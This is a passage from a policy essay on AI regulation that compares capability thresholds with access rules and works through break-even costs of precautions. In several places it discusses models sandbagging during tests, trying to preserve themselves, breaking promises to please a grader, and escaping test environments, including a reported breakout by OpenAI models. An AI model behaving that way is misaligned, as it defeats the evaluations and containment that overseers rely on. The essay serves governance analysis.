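The third premise needs little defence. Courts can't reverse a death, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. A stolen copy of a model may be as hard to recover. But most harms from AI are less serious. A bank can reconsider a rejected loan application, and an airline can pay a refund that its chatbot wrongly promised. The premise therefore supports early action only for some systems.

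The fourth premise is true in a narrow sense. A model that cannot write a working attack on a power company's software cannot carry one out, however malicious its aims. But capability alone is a poor guide to expected harm. A simple program can flood a valley if an engineer gives it control of a dam. A highly capable model that can only send text to one careful reader is much more limited, although it could still mislead that reader.

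Capability and access together determine how much harm a system can do. Once it accounts for both, the argument supports imposing some duties before the most capable systems get much access, but not banning those systems or making capability the only trigger for AI law.

One objection is that most capable systems have done no serious harm. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If only one in 100 models above a threshold would ever cause a disaster, the law would burden 99 harmless models to catch the dangerous one. This is a strong argument against expensive duties for every capable model.

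A good record with past models is weaker as an argument against all precautions, because it tells us less about models that are more capable and have more access. The same essay expresses great worry about future systems. The break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 also make the record look less reassuring than it did when the essay appeared, though none of them caused a catastrophe.

The case for capability triggers rests on regulators not knowing a model's aims, but capability tests depend partly on the model's cooperation. A model may hold back during testing, so regulators who distrust its aims can't fully trust a low score.

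Regulators can partly address this problem by using evidence that a model can't distort by deliberately performing badly, such as training compute and research spending, which come from records of chips and money. High scores also remain good evidence of capability, so regulators should be more willing to add duties after a high score than to remove them after a low one.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger for regulation because such tests can't reveal failures nobody has thought of. They want governments to be able to stop training runs above a compute limit, and would use broad tests of ability only to help adjust that limit. They are right about unknown failures, but a FLOP count doesn't reveal how a model will fail either.

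### Rules about purpose and rules about access

The third objection, that capability without access does little, also suggests a remedy, which is to regulate access. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats controlling an AI system's motivations and controlling its options as separate problems. A similar distinction is useful in law, between rules about purpose and rules about access. Rules about purpose depend on what a person or system is trying to achieve. Rules about access cover a system's tools, permissions and human supervisors, which an inspector can check without knowing anyone's intentions.

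| Question for an inspector | Type of rule | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this customer plan to commit fraud? | Purpose | The customer's statements and conduct |
| Is the agent trying to preserve itself? | Purpose, but the system's own | No reliable source yet |
| Can the agent reach the internet? | Access | Network settings and an attempt to connect |
| Which passwords and accounts can it use? | Access | The company's records of permissions |
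| Can it change security software without a person's approval? | Access | The approval system and its logs |
| Who can stop it, and how quickly? | Access | A timed drill |

In the accounting firm example, a rule that the agent may send files only to a short list of approved addresses would stop the bank details from leaving, provided the agent could not get around the block. This would hold whether an employee gave a criminal instruction, the agent misunderstood an honest one, or the agent was pursuing an aim from training. Only the first case would clearly fall under a rule against using AI for theft.

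Access rules also fit different deployment contexts better than a single judgement about a model does. The same model could draft letters with almost no restrictions, work on a firm's test software with some, and manage live payments only under close supervision. The firm's duties would grow with the access it gave the model, so it would have a reason to give no more than the job required.

These rules make agents less useful, because much of an agent's value comes from its access. Human approval is also slow. If an agent makes 2,000 changes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours. The firm would need several reviewers, or people would click "approve" without reading. Lawmakers should therefore require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage, such as turning off monitoring, copying model weights or giving the agent new permissions.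 Software can block or record the rest.

Restrictions on access can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Regulators need some evidence of a system's capabilities to know how strong its containment should be, so access rules can't replace capability tests altogether. Capability thresholds are better suited to this purpose than to identifying systems with bad aims.

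Restrictions on an AI system's access cannot permanently replace work on its motivations. Carlsmith is concerned with situations where an AI system could succeed at going rogue. A system that manages a power grid or runs a laboratory will sometimes be in that position, because the usual restrictions would leave it unable to do the job. Developers also can't rely on restrictions after publishing a model's weights, since whoever downloads them decides what access the model gets. Both problems are reasons for extra scrutiny before a developer publishes weights or a company gives a system broad powers.

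### What is a precaution worth?

Even a sensible precaution can cost too much. A simple break-even calculation helps to separate the cases, though all the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would halve a possible loss. Its expected benefit is half the loss multiplied by the chance that the loss would otherwise occur. The precaution pays when:

chance of loss × loss ÷ 2 > $50 million

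A precaution that costs $50 million and would halve a possible loss of $100 billion breaks even if the chance of that loss is 0.1%. If the possible loss is only $100 million, the precaution can't save more than it costs, because halving even a certain loss would save $50 million. Regulators can therefore reject it for the smaller danger without knowing the system's aims.

The probability of the larger danger matters a great deal, but it is hard to estimate when a system's aims are unknown. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where historical data and known kinds of failure allow precise estimates of risk. An expert who thinks a new agent is probably harmless might put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, while another might say 1 in 100, and there is no record of similar agents to show which estimate is better.

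| Chance of losing $100 billion | Expected loss prevented | Net result after paying $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | $45 million worse off |
| 0.1% | $50 million | Breaks even |
| 1% | $500 million | $450 million better off |

The two experts disagree about whether to take the precaution. Taking it needlessly wastes $45 million on average, while wrongly refusing it gives up $450 million. If these are the only two possibilities, the precaution is worth taking when there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the more worried expert is right. Regulators can use this threshold without deciding which expert to believe.

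The same calculation can show when testing is worthwhile. If each expert is equally likely to be right, taking the precaution has an expected net benefit of $202.5 million. If a perfect test could show in advance which expert was right, society would take the precaution only when it was worth the cost, and the expected net benefit would rise to $225 million. The test would be worth up to the difference, $22.5 million. Real tests are imperfect and worth less, but this helps to justify spending a few million dollars on evaluations before imposing a $50 million safeguard, provided the evaluations happen before the dangerous use.

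This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a big enough disaster, attach a small probability to it and justify almost any restriction. To guard against this, the high estimate needs some evidence behind it, such as a successful attack in a test or a model whose behavior doesn't match its stated commitments. The precaution also needs evidence that it works. If it reduced the possible loss by only 5%, the break-even chance would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the precaution would break even only at the top of the experts' range.

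Costs to users count too. If a safeguard also delayed a useful medical system and cost patients and hospitals the equivalent of another $450 million, the total cost would be $500 million and the break-even chance would again be 1%. A cheap restriction on access will often be justified when a long delay is not, even if both address the same danger.

The calculation treats a $100 billion loss as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a $100 million one. For irreversible harms, this probably understates the case for caution, because society can learn from a small loss and do better next time but may not get that chance after a very large one.

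### Matching the rule to the danger

Regulating by purpose is usually the right approach when an identifiable person misuses AI. Police can investigate a fraudster, a court can infer intent from messages and payments, and the threat of prison may deter others. A company that hosts a model can compare a customer's stated purpose with the account's activity. General restrictions on the model would add little, because most people who use it to write persuasive letters are not fraudsters. Regulating by purpose is less suitable for an anonymous attacker seeking a weapon of mass destruction, because one success could be catastrophic. In that case, identity checks and limits on the model's most dangerous functions are better than relying on punishment afterwards.

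For modest harms, rules about use and liability after the fact are generally enough, whether the cause is a careless user or a fault in the system. Cheap precautions can still make sense. A $50,000 precaution that halved a possible loss of $100 million would be worth its cost if the chance of that loss were above 0.1%. Telling people that software influenced a decision and letting them correct mistakes are often cheap too. But lawmakers should count the total harm, because a small bias in hiring software can affect thousands of people who each lose too little to sue.

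The argument for capability triggers succeeds when a system's own conduct could cause irreversible harm, because regulators can't yet verify the system's aims and can't count on deterring it or repairing the damage. The layered design described earlier suits this case, provided that test results determine how strict the access limits are and that the limits apply before the developer's own staff start using the system.

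Evidence about a model's aims should still count. If a model breaks its promises when it thinks the grader would approve, that is a good reason to restrict its access further. A reassuring result deserves less weight, because it covers only the aims and situations that somebody thought to test. A developer could use such results to support a request for looser limits, but the developer would also need evidence that the remaining limits would hold if the results were wrong.
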